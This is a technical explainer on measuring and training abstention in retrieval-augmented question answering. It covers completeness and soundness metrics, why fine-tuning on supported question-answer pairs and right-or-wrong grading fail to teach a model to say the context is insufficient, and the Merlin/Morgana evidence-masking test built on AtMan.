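# Completeness and soundness in question answering from retrieved documents: why training for accuracy does not teach a model to abstain

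## Two ways to fail when answering from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for getting a language model to answer questions from a particular collection of documents, such as a company's contracts or a planning authority's case files. A retriever searches the collection and returns a few passages that look relevant to the question. A generator, which is the language model, then writes an answer from the question and those passages, which are called the context. Without the context, the model has only what it learned in its original training, which cannot have covered the terms of a particular supplier's contract.

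Developers often adapt a model to this job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Here each example is a question with a context and a reference answer, and the training makes the reference answers more probable. This teaches the model to answer, but the job also requires it to abstain, that is, to state explicitly that the context does not settle the question. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2026) prompts every model in its experiments to output the single word "Reject" when the answer is not in the context.

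Models often have reason to abstain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that 55.4% of the contexts in Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, did not contain enough information to answer. They also found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieval to 52% with it, Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These models are from 2024, and the rates will differ for current ones.

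### One question, two contexts

Parcalabescu's article *Bounding Hallucinations*, which accompanies the paper of the same title by Deiseroth and colleagues, illustrates both ways of failing with an invented case. A buyer finds a defect in a delivery and reports it to the supplier in a signed letter fifteen working days later. The question is whether the letter came in time. The contract requires notice within ten working days of discovery, so the answer is no.

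Now suppose the retriever misses that clause and returns only another one from the same contract, which requires notice of a defect to be in writing. The signed letter meets that condition, so a model that applies the only rule in the context answers that the notice is in time. This is wrong, and nothing in the answer marks it as a guess. The model cannot detect that a clause is missing, but it does not need to. The question is whether the notice met a deadline, and the context does not set one, so a lawyer with the same page would say that the file does not settle the matter.

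With two contexts and three possible responses, there are six outcomes:

| | Correct answer: "No, too late" | Wrong answer: "Yes, in time" | Abstention: "The context does not settle this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence present** (the ten-day clause is there) | *a*: the desired outcome | *b*: a misreading | *c*: a needless refusal |
| **Evidence absent** (only the written-form clause is there) | *d*: a lucky guess or a memory | *e*: an unsupported answer | *f*: the desired outcome |

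Each letter stands for the number of test questions in that cell. Completeness is how often the model answers correctly when the context contains the evidence, *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*). Soundness is how often it avoids a wrong answer when the evidence is missing, (*d* + *f*) / (*d* + *e* + *f*). Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the completeness error and the soundness error, which together yield a lower bound on how much information the answers draw from the context.

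A wrong answer counts against completeness, not soundness, when the documents contain the evidence needed to answer correctly. Such errors are not rare in practice. Even with sufficient context, the models that Joren and colleagues tested usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions.

Sorting questions into the two rows takes some judgement. Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, where "plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. In their examples, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

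The columns also simplify matters. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, imagines a model whose knowledge covers trade negotiations between two countries but not their outcome. The model could say it has no information about the outcome, invent a 15% cut in tariffs, report the talks but say it does not know their result, or express doubt about everything, including the talks. In the contract case, a similar partial reply would be that the letter satisfies the written-form clause but that no deadline appears in the context. This reply counts as abstention under the definition above, and it is much more useful to the buyer than "Reject" alone.

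### Where the two words come from

Completeness and soundness are terms from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a statement is true. The verifier cannot trust the prover. The system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It is sound if no prover, even a dishonest one, can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with some small probability. In the Merlin-Arthur variant, where Merlin is the prover and Arthur is the verifier, the standard thresholds require Arthur to accept a true statement with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3.

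Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, applied completeness and soundness to classifiers that see only a selected part of their input and may reply "Don't know!". They wanted both measures because accuracy alone cannot show what a classification is based on. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. A selector that passes on a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island lets the classifier reach perfect accuracy, although neither patch is evidence of a boat or an island. If a hostile selector swaps the patches, the classifier mislabels the pictures. Soundness measures how well a classifier resists that kind of swap.

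The same difficulty arises when a model answers from documents. Parcalabescu lists three ways to reach a right answer: reading the retrieved passage, remembering the answer from pre-training, and relying on an irrelevant cue such as the phrasing of the question. Counting right answers doesn't show which one a model used, but removing the evidence shows whether it was reading the passage, because only then does it lose the answer.

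Soundness is a weaker notion for language models than for proof systems, where it holds against every possible prover. Testers of a language model measure it against only one way of removing evidence (in the experiments of Deiseroth and colleagues, a procedure called Morgana). A weak procedure may miss the contexts that would mislead the model most.

### Does a remembered answer count?

Cell *d* holds the correct answers that the model gave without evidence, and definitions of soundness differ on whether these count as sound. Under the definition above, loose soundness, a model passes if it abstains or happens to be right. Wäldchen and colleagues use it, as do Deiseroth and colleagues. Parcalabescu uses strict soundness, *f* / (*d* + *e* + *f*), under which only abstention passes. Figures under the two definitions are not comparable, since the loose figure can never be lower than the strict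 one.

The gap between them can be large. Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of these correct answers to memory, since the models also got many of the questions right with no documents. Some of the rest were lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question like the one about the contract, a model that guessed at random without the ten-day clause would have a loose soundness of 50%. For other correct answers, the context supplied part of a chain of facts and the model's memory supplied the rest. A few answers probably did have support in the context but were counted as unsupported, because the contexts were sorted by an automatic classifier that agreed with human labels on only 93% of 115 test cases.

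Deiseroth and colleagues also saw signs that models answer from memory. They hid a growing share of the context from small instruction-tuned models, starting with the parts that mattered most, and tracked the probability of the correct answer. The probability fell at first, then rose again when almost none of the context remained. They interpret this rise as the models falling back on what they had learned in pre-training.

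There is a reasonable case for the loose definition. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that combines the context with its own knowledge, and they point out that abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would throw away many correct answers, which is a real loss for a general assistant. Deiseroth and colleagues have a more technical reason, which is that their procedure for removing evidence sometimes leaves some behind, and a model that uses the remaining evidence to answer correctly has not made an error.

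For a system that answers from private documents, strict soundness is nonetheless the better measure. Models have often memorised the public benchmarks that testers use, but they cannot have memorised a supplier's contract. Memorised answers move benchmark questions from cell *e* to cell *d*, which raises loose soundness. The same habit of answering without evidence produces wrong answers about the contract, so loose soundness overstates how safe the system will be in use. To measure strict soundness, though, the tester must be confident that the evidence is gone.

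### A hundred questions

A count of correct answers tells us little about a system, as an invented example shows. Three systems that read equally well each receive the same 100 questions, 80 with a context that supports an answer and 20 without. Each system answers 72 of the 80 supported questions correctly and the other 8 incorrectly. On the 20 unsupported questions, System A answers all of them incorrectly, System B abstains on all of them, and System C answers all of them and gets 10 right from memory.

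| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 72 | 72 | 82 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 8 | 18 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Completeness | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Loose soundness | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Strict soundness | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Systems A and B have the same number of correct answers and the same completeness, but they are at opposite ends of the soundness scale. This matters to anyone using the answers, because the answers A gives are right 72% of the time, compared with 90% for B. System C would rank first on a leaderboard of correct answers. On an archive it has never seen, it could not use the 10 remembered answers and would perform the same as System A.

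Either measure is easy to maximise on its own. A system that always answers can reach 100% completeness if it reads well enough, but its strict soundness is zero because it never abstains. A system that always abstains has perfect loose and strict soundness, but it is useless because its completeness is zero.

Abstaining at random only moves a system along the line between these extremes. If System A refused a random 30% of all questions, its soundness would rise from 0% to 30%, but its completeness would fall from 90% to 63%. A system has to abstain more often when the evidence is missing than when it is present, so an increase in soundness can't be interpreted without knowing how completeness changed.

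Merging completeness and soundness into one score reintroduces the problem, because the score then depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a scorer counts abstention as correct whenever the evidence is missing. Parcalabescu describes a test on German planning law with 78 items that the case file settles and 22 that it does not. A system that read perfectly but never abstained would score 78% there, and one that always abstained would score 22%. On the Musique contexts, 55.4% of which are insufficient, the order would flip. A perfect reader that always answered and had no memory to fall back on would score 44.6%, while a system that always abstained would score 55.4%. Completeness and soundness do not depend on the mix, because each is calculated from only one row of the table.

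### Grounded is not the same as true

Both measures assess grounding, which is whether an answer follows from the context, not whether it is true. Karpowicz states that an answer can be correct without being supported, or supported but false.

The contract case can illustrate both failures. If the ten-day clause is missing and the model answers "too late" because short deadlines are common in such contracts, the answer is true but ungrounded. Conversely, suppose that the parties later extended the deadline to twenty working days, and the retriever returns the old clause without the amendment. The model compares ten working days with fifteen and answers that the notice came too late, which follows from the context but is false. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit, since the model will treat misinformation in the documents as "proof" and pass it on. Joren and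 colleagues deliberately define sufficient context so that it can still contain the wrong answer.

Joren and colleagues found cases where the source contradicted the benchmark's reference answer, so the benchmark marked a model wrong for following the source. These cases increase the measured completeness error even though the model did what a grounded system should do.

People use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of fault, which causes some confusion. Deiseroth and colleagues use it for any answer, other than a rejection, that the evidence in the context does not support. *Lecture 9*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) write-up of a lecture by Adam Kalai, uses it for false information that a language model outputs, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* similarly applies it to "plausible falsehoods". The lucky "too late" is a hallucination only if the word means an unsupported answer, and the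 answer from the outdated clause is one only if it means a false answer.

It is easier to check whether the evidence supports an answer than whether the answer is true. Karpowicz argues that a checker can judge support from the answer and the evidence alone, but that nothing inside a model can be relied on in every case to show that an answer is true. Whoever maintains the archive is responsible for checking whether the supplier's contract still says ten days.

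## Why question-answer pairs do not teach a model to abstain

Suppose the developer of System A, which never abstained, fine-tunes it on thousands of questions whose contexts all contain the answer. Completeness will probably rise, since the model gets practice at finding answers in text. But minimising the training loss does not require soundness to rise too.

### The loss has no term for missing evidence

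A language model produces an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, including the marker that ends it, gives the probability of the whole answer. Standard fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of this loss over the training examples:

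loss = −log₂ *p*(*y* | *q*, *C*)

Here *q* is the question, *C* is the context and *y* is the reference answer. The loss is 3 bits if the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1/8, 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and 0 bits if it is 1. Developers normally use the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.

On the contract question, a careful model answers "too late" when the ten-day clause is in the context and outputs "Reject" when it is not. A guessing model also answers "too late" when the clause is there, but when it is missing, the model guesses from the rest of the context. If every training context contains the evidence, the two models give identical outputs on the whole training set. Both can reach zero loss, so a developer cannot tell them apart even from a perfect training result.

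Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* that minimising the loss on supported contexts leaves a model's behaviour on unsupported contexts undetermined. They assume a finite set of training inputs, each with one fixed target, and a model flexible enough to produce any output distribution on any of these inputs. The result follows because the loss contains no term for unsupported contexts, so two models that differ only on unsupported contexts have the same loss.

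Adding more supported pairs would not help, because none of the terms they add to the loss concerns a missing clause. However, as Li and colleagues point out, the proposition is about what the loss determines, not what a real network learns. A real network uses the same parameters for every context, so training on supported contexts will also change what it does on unsupported ones. This side effect can make the model less likely to abstain on them.

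### How training can erode abstention

Many models abstain some of the time before a developer fine-tunes them. Fine-tuning on supported questions tends to reduce this, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to 1. When training makes "No" more likely, the other first tokens become less likely in total, including "Reject", which the model uses to abstain.

Training discourages refusal most strongly on the questions where the model is most likely to refuse. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and each training step lowers the score of a wrong token in proportion to that token's current probability. If the model gives "Reject" a probability of 20% on a supported question, the step lowers that token's score 200 times as much as it would at 0.1%. The developer wants this on a supported question, where refusing is needless,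 but the lower score may carry over to questions the model should refuse.

A toy model with two parameters can show how. Let the log-odds of rejecting rather than answering be *b* − *we*, where *e* is 1 if the evidence is present and 0 if it is absent. The parameter *b* is a general tendency to reject, and *w* is how far the evidence reduces it. Start with *b* = 2 and *w* = 3. Since *e* = 1 in every training example, the loss depends only on *b* − *w*, and gradient descent lowers *b* by exactly as much as it raises *w*. The results are as follows:

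| | Needless refusals (evidence present) | Correct abstentions (evidence absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 88% |
| Needless refusals down to 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Needless refusals down to 0.1% | 0.1% | 28% |

The toy model loses most of its abstentions without training on any examples that lacked evidence. But this result depends on how the model represents the evidence. If *e* were −1 rather than 0 when the evidence is absent, the rise in *w* would exactly cancel the fall in *b*, and abstention on those questions would not change. In general, the more similarly the model represents contexts with and without the evidence, the more the training carries over from one to the other. A failed retrieval often resembles a successful one, with the same contract and vocabulary but one clause missing, so some loss of abstention seems likely.

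How much fine-tuning reduces a model's tendency to abstain has to be measured. Deiseroth and colleagues found that soundness fell after standard fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but a model that never abstained before fine-tuning has no such tendency to reduce.

### What checking the evidence is worth

The obvious remedy is to add unanswerable questions whose reference answer is "Reject" to the training set. A short calculation shows how much this changes the model's incentive to check the evidence.

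Let *u* be the share of training questions that are unanswerable. The loss on an answerable question splits into two parts: one for the decision to answer at all, and one for choosing the right answer given that decision. Only the decision matters here. A model that cannot tell answerable from unanswerable questions has to give "Reject" the same probability, *s*, on all of them. Its average loss on the decision is

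−*u* log₂ *s* − (1 − *u*) log₂ (1 − *s*)

This is smallest when *s* = *u*, where it equals *H*(*u*), the binary entropy of *u*. A model that checks the evidence can reject exactly the unanswerable questions, which reduces its loss on the decision to zero. So checking can reduce this loss by at most *H*(*u*) per question.

| Share of unanswerable questions, *u* | Saving from checking the evidence, *H*(*u*) |
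|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0 bits |

If every training question is answerable, a model that always answers already has zero loss on the decision to answer or abstain, so checking whether a question is answerable does not reduce the loss. The same is true if every question is unanswerable and the model always abstains. Any mix of the two gives the model some incentive to check. When 1% of questions are unanswerable, checking reduces the loss by an average of only about 0.08 bits per question, but this amounts to about 8 bits for each unanswerable question.

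The calculation rests on a weak assumption that a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones without checking the evidence. It may find an easier cue. Suppose a third of the questions are unanswerable, and the developer made 90% of these by attaching a passage on an unrelated subject. If answerable questions never have such passages, a model can reject that 90% without working out whether any passage supports an answer. Checking the evidence properly then saves only 0.19 bits per question instead of 0.92. The incentive to check therefore depends on how hard it is to spot the unanswerable questions by other means, as well as on how many there are.

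### A test with matched contexts

Li and colleagues tested these ideas in September 2026 with a training method called Regime Boundary Alignment (RBA). They give each question three contexts. The supported context contains the documents needed to answer. The conflicting context adds distractors, which are related documents that do not support the answer. The no-support context keeps the distractors and removes the supporting documents. The target is the correct answer for the first two contexts and "Insufficient information." for the third.

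Every question appears both with and without support, so the model cannot tell from the wording whether to abstain. The conflicting context also keeps the model from treating a distractor as a reason to abstain. One of the three contexts calls for abstention, so *u* is 1/3 by count. But the abstention term has half the weight of each answer term, so the effective share is 1/5 and checking saves 0.72 bits per unit of weight.

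The contexts came from four question-answering benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. The training set had 2,000 questions with distractors found by BM25, a keyword search method, plus 147 hard examples from TriviaQA. The test set had 863 other questions, each in a supported and a no-support version. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds.

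The table gives two rates, averaged over the four benchmarks. Completeness is the share of supported questions on which the output matches the reference answer. The strict soundness error is the share of no-support questions that the model answers at all.

| Training | Correct answers with support | Answers given without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 100% |
| Answers only | 66.13% | 100% |
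| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, and abstentions on another question's distractors | 65.62% | 66.58% |
| Full RBA | 66.13% | 0% |
| RBA without the 147 hard examples | 64.64% | 0% |

Training on answers alone raised completeness by more than 60 percentage points but left strict soundness at zero. Some of that gain may come from learning to phrase answers as the benchmark does, because exact matching marks a correct but wordy answer as wrong. Full RBA kept the gain and eliminated the unsupported answers. Its estimated effect on completeness, compared with training on answers only, was −0.58 percentage points (95% interval −1.84 to 0.67). In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, unsupported answers also fell from 100% to 0%, and completeness changed by less than 0.2 points.

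This comparison is close to a controlled test of the loss argument, because the answers-only version uses the same answer terms and omits only the abstention term. The untrained model already answered every unsupported question when it had no instruction to abstain, so the comparison shows that fine-tuning on answers failed to teach abstention, not that it eroded it. Training only on abstentions produced the opposite failure, a model that refused every question, as the entropy calculation would suggest for *u* = 1.

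The model in the fourth row of the table saw just as many abstention examples, but their distractors came from other questions, which made them easy to recognise. It learned to refuse when the documents were plainly about something else, but still answered two thirds of the test questions whose documents were on topic but insufficient. It answered 99.22% of these questions on TriviaQA, compared with 50–59% on the other three benchmarks. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to TriviaQA's focus on single facts that a model is likely to have memorised.

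Divide-Then-Align (DTA) is another method that includes abstention targets. It sorts training examples by whether the model already knows the answer and whether the retrieved documents contain it, and trains the model to abstain when neither source is enough. In this experiment, DTA answered every unsupported question and got only 33.74% of the supported ones right. However, DTA is designed to permit answers from memory, which strict soundness penalises. Developers of a competing method also ran the comparison, so it is weak evidence against DTA in general.

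The confidence scores of a model trained only on answers were not good enough for a developer to discard its low-confidence answers instead of training it to abstain. Li and colleagues ranked each model's outputs on both kinds of test question by confidence and measured what share they could keep with no more than 10% wrong. They could keep 1.33% of the outputs from the model trained only on answers and 86.96% of those from full RBA. When the support was missing, the answers-only model usually still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the abstention.

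The main limit of RBA is that the model learns to abstain in only a narrow range of cases. It still abstained when the retrieval method was changed to dense retrieval, which searches by meaning rather than keywords, and answered only 0.10% of the questions when that method missed the evidence. But when the context included only one of the supporting documents, it answered 83.07% of the questions. On three sets of artificial examples where the context was insufficient in other ways, it answered between 76.50% and 99.30%. The researchers conclude that the boundary the model learned between answering and abstaining is specific to retrieval misses.

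This kind of gap follows from the loss argument. The no-support training contexts contained no supporting documents, so the loss had no term for contexts that contained only some of the evidence. The contract case is like those partial contexts because the written-form clause bears on whether the notice was valid and only the deadline is missing. RBA as tested might well not help the buyer.

The paper's figures for its main result also differ. The abstract reports that unsupported answers fell by more than sixty percentage points, whereas the detailed results show a fall from 100% to 0% on every benchmark. Both show a clear reduction, but the test contexts were built in the same way as the training contexts, so a perfect score does not guarantee similar results on a real archive.

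### Right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

The argument so far applies to supervised training, where the model imitates reference answers. Developers also grade models, to choose between them and to train them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a separate reason that grading discourages abstention.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing never scores worse on average, however small *p* is. On the yes-or-no contract question, a coin toss earns half a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the 2025 paper used this kind of grading, and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit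 for admitting ignorance.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. On many questions, good documents raise the probability *p* of a correct answer, but right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search fails. This grading does more harm than the fine-tuning loss because it gives a model a higher score for guessing when evidence is missing, while the loss on supported examples is the same whether or not the model would guess in that case.

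The proposed correction is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points, and 0.9 means 9 points. (The 2025 text prints 2 for the middle value, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the coin toss on the contract question loses a point on average, so abstaining becomes the better choice.

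Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, tested how grading affects the choice between methods. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they then had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the same outputs were scored with one point deducted for each error, the method improved every model's score, and Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

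These questions came without documents, so the experiment tests memory rather than reading. This matters for a system that answers from an archive, because the confidence threshold applies to the probability that an answer is true, not that the documents support it. A model that is 95% sure of something from memory should answer under a threshold of 0.9, even if the context contains nothing on the subject. Strict soundness would count that answer as an error. To reward grounding, a grader has to give credit for abstaining when the evidence is missing. If abstaining in that case earns a full point and any answer earns nothing, the model does best by abstaining whenever the evidence is more likely to be missing than its answer is to earn the point.

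### Some training does raise abstention

Fine-tuning does not always harm abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer directly, including some with missing information, false premises or no known answer. An automatic judge, which was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, classified each response as an abstention or not.

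They tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after every training stage, to see what each stage did. The base model, Llama 3.1, is trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of responses that people or other models preferred over the alternatives. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. They ran the comparison at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the table, "Abstention" is how often the model abstained on questions that called for it.

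| Stage | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 23 points without improving its abstention, but it raised both in the larger model. DPO then increased abstention by 10 points in both models. These figures contradict the general claim that fine-tuning destroys abstention, but they are compatible with the loss argument because the training sets were much broader than a list of supported question-answer pairs.

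The averages also hide that abstention on questions whose context lacked key details dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, even as it improved in most other categories. This category includes Musique and other reading tests with unanswerable questions, so it is the closest match to a failed retrieval. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few prompts of this kind, but they did not test this by changing the data. Of the results here, this drop is the most similar to the erosion in the toy model, because the base model sometimes abstained before fine-tuning.

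The decline after RLVR is only one or two points, which is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the argument about grading, because a program that checks a final answer gives no credit for "I don't know". Abstention fell further in two models given extra training to reason step by step. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it and s1.1 on 43%, while the models they were built from abstained on 66% and 71%, respectively. Both reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. But o1, another reasoning model of the same generation, abstained on 66%, about as often as the ordinary models, so reasoning training does not necessarily reduce abstention. These models are now old, and the exact rates will not hold for current ones.

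It therefore matters which situations the examples in a fine-tuning set cover. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend adding more prompts with insufficient context to supervised fine-tuning. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that those contexts should stay on the topic of the question and that some should contain part of the evidence.

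## Measuring completeness and soundness on a test set

To measure both errors, a tester needs a set of questions, each with a reference answer and a context that contains the evidence for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every question with its unaltered context, and keep the questions that it answers correctly.
2. Build two altered versions of each remaining context. Merlin hides text that the answer does not depend on, which gives the helpful version. Morgana hides text that it does depend on, which gives the stripped version.
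3. Run the model on both versions with the same prompt as before.
4. Score the outputs. On the helpful version, a wrong answer or an abstention is a completeness error. On the stripped version, a wrong answer is a soundness error, and under strict soundness so is a correct one.
5. Report both error rates, the number of questions behind them and the accuracy from step 1.

Questions that were unanswerable from the start should be counted separately, because Morgana has no evidence to remove and the model should abstain on every version of their context.

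### Keeping only the questions the model gets right

Step 1 makes this a conditional evaluation, which Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues introduced to separate how well a model answers from whether its answers depend on the context. If a model misreads the contract with the ten-day clause included, the tester learns very little from a second wrong answer with the clause removed.

Conditional completeness is measured only on questions that the model answers correctly from the unaltered context, so the completeness error counts only the answers that are no longer correct when Merlin shortens the context. Conditional completeness can therefore be high even for a model that answers few questions correctly. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a conditional completeness of 98% on SQuAD2.0, a benchmark of questions about single paragraphs, but it answered only 31% of the questions correctly.

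Conditioning on correct answers also means that different models are measured on different questions. Standard fine-tuning raised the same model's accuracy to 74%. With 1,000 test questions, its conditional figures would be computed from about 310 questions before fine-tuning and 740 after, and many of the added questions are probably harder. A change in soundness could then partly reflect the different questions. To rule this out, a tester can compare the two models on the questions that both answer correctly.

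### How AtMan finds the evidence

Merlin and Morgana both use AtMan (short for "attention manipulation"), a method that Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) developed to explain the outputs of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes information between tokens through attention. In each layer, it scores each token it can attend to and converts the scores into weights, which set how much information it uses from each one. AtMan lowers the influence of one token at a time and measures how much worse the model then predicts a given output.

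In the 2023 paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the output to explain is "fries". AtMan runs the model once on the full prompt, then once for each token, with that token suppressed. Suppressing "burgers" hurts the prediction most, so "burgers" gets the highest relevance score.

The original method multiplies a token's attention scores by 0.1, so some of its influence remains. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues instead set the scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights exactly zero. The stripped version needs this complete masking, since a model might still use a clause that was only partly suppressed. However, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues found that partial suppression located evidence better than complete masking. A tester could use partial suppression to rank the text and complete masking to hide it.

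AtMan locates evidence fairly well. On SQuAD, where annotators have marked the answer in each paragraph, its mean average precision was 73.7%. This measures how consistently the marked tokens received the highest scores. The best competing method reached 72.7%, and two general-purpose methods reached about 50%.

### What Merlin and Morgana hide

The tester divides the context into *N* units, which can be sentences or tokens. AtMan hides each unit on its own, and the tester records the probability of the reference answer, *p*(correct), and of an abstention, *p*(reject). Each unit then gets two scores:

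Merlin's score = *p*(correct)

Morgana's score = 1 − *p*(correct) − *p*(reject)

Merlin hides the units with the highest Merlin scores because the model is most likely to be right without them. Morgana's score is the probability of any other output, which the method treats as a wrong answer. Morgana therefore hides the units whose absence is most likely to produce an error. In the main experiments, each procedure hides 60% of the units, rounded down.

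Suppose the contract context has five clauses, and the buyer's letter again arrives fifteen working days after the defect is discovered. The probabilities below are invented.

| Hidden clause | "Too late" (correct) | "Reject" | Any other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A: report defects within ten working days | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| B: give notice in writing | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
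| C: inspect the goods on arrival | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| D: supplier repairs within thirty working days | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| E: delivery is to the buyer's warehouse | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Sixty per cent of five is three, so Merlin and Morgana each hide three. Merlin hides D, B and C, which have the highest values in the "correct" column, and leaves the deadline and the delivery clause. Morgana hides A, E and C, which have the highest values in the last column, and leaves the written-form clause and a thirty-day period that applies only to repairs. A model that applies either of these literally will answer "in time".

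Morgana's rule can penalize a model that already abstains well. Suppose that with only clause A hidden, a second model gives "Reject" a probability of 0.93, the correct answer 0.05 and all other answers combined 0.02. With any other clause hidden, those other answers get between 0.03 and 0.07. Clause A has the lowest Morgana score of the five, so Morgana leaves the deadline in the context. The model reads it and correctly answers "too late". That answer passes loose soundness but fails strict soundness, although the model did nothing wrong.

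Parcalabescu describes a simpler rule that ranks units once, by the probability of the correct answer. Merlin hides units from one end of the ranking and Morgana hides them from the other. Under that rule, Morgana hides clause A from both models. The simpler rule suits strict soundness better, whereas the two-score rule searches for contexts that produce wrong answers, which are what loose soundness counts.

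Both rules can fail when the context repeats information. If a summary at the end of the contract restates the ten-day deadline, hiding either copy alone barely changes the answer, so neither looks important and both may remain. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues found this problem in images, where one object covers many patches, and solved it by suppressing similar patches together. With documents, a tester can treat repeated passages as one unit.

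### How much to hide and what it costs

Morgana may leave the evidence in place when hiding too little text, and Merlin may remove it when hiding too much. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct answer against the share of text hidden. They chose 60% because, at that level, the probability stayed high with Merlin's masking and low with Morgana's on all three of their benchmarks. In models without fine-tuning, moderate masking by Merlin raised the probability above its level on the full context, because it removed distracting text. Completeness is therefore a best-case figure, and a model may do worse on the text a retriever actually returns.

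Hiding a fixed 60% of the text suits some contexts better than others. If the evidence takes up more than 40% of the text, Merlin has to hide some of it. If the context has only one unit, 60% rounds down to zero and Morgana hides nothing. In a file of 200 sentences, Morgana hides 120, far more than a retriever loses when it misses one clause. The model may easily detect such a large gap. Testing smaller shares as well would better imitate a retriever that misses only a little.

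The ideal Morgana would try every possible selection and keep the most misleading one. With five sentences and three to hide, there are only 10 selections. With 40 sentences and 24 to hide, there are about 63 billion, and without a fixed share there are over a trillion. AtMan needs one pass of the model per sentence, so 40 passes, and both procedures can use the same ones. (Scoring "Reject" as well as the reference answer can take a second pass per sentence.)

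This shortcut assumes that the effect of hiding several sentences together follows from the effect of hiding each one alone, which is not always true. A tester can check the shortcut against the full search on short contexts. Wäldchen and colleagues consider searching 3,432 selections easily feasible for their classifiers. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search, but the January 2026 version of the paper does not include that comparison.

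Each AtMan pass processes the whole context, so doubling a document's length doubles both the number of passes and the length of each, which at least quadruples the computation. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues suggest scoring whole paragraphs to reduce the number of passes. AtMan needs little more memory than an ordinary run of the model, whereas methods that trace gradients back through the network need more than twice as much.

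### Sentences or tokens, masking or deletion

Masking individual tokens locates the evidence more precisely than masking whole sentences, but it is slower. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues built these contexts during training as well as testing. On SQuAD, this added 3 to 8 seconds to each training step with sentences and 22 to 68 seconds with tokens, depending on the model. Models trained either way had similar accuracy, completeness and soundness. Sentence masking kept the evidence in Merlin's versions more often, which the researchers attributed to having fewer units to choose from.

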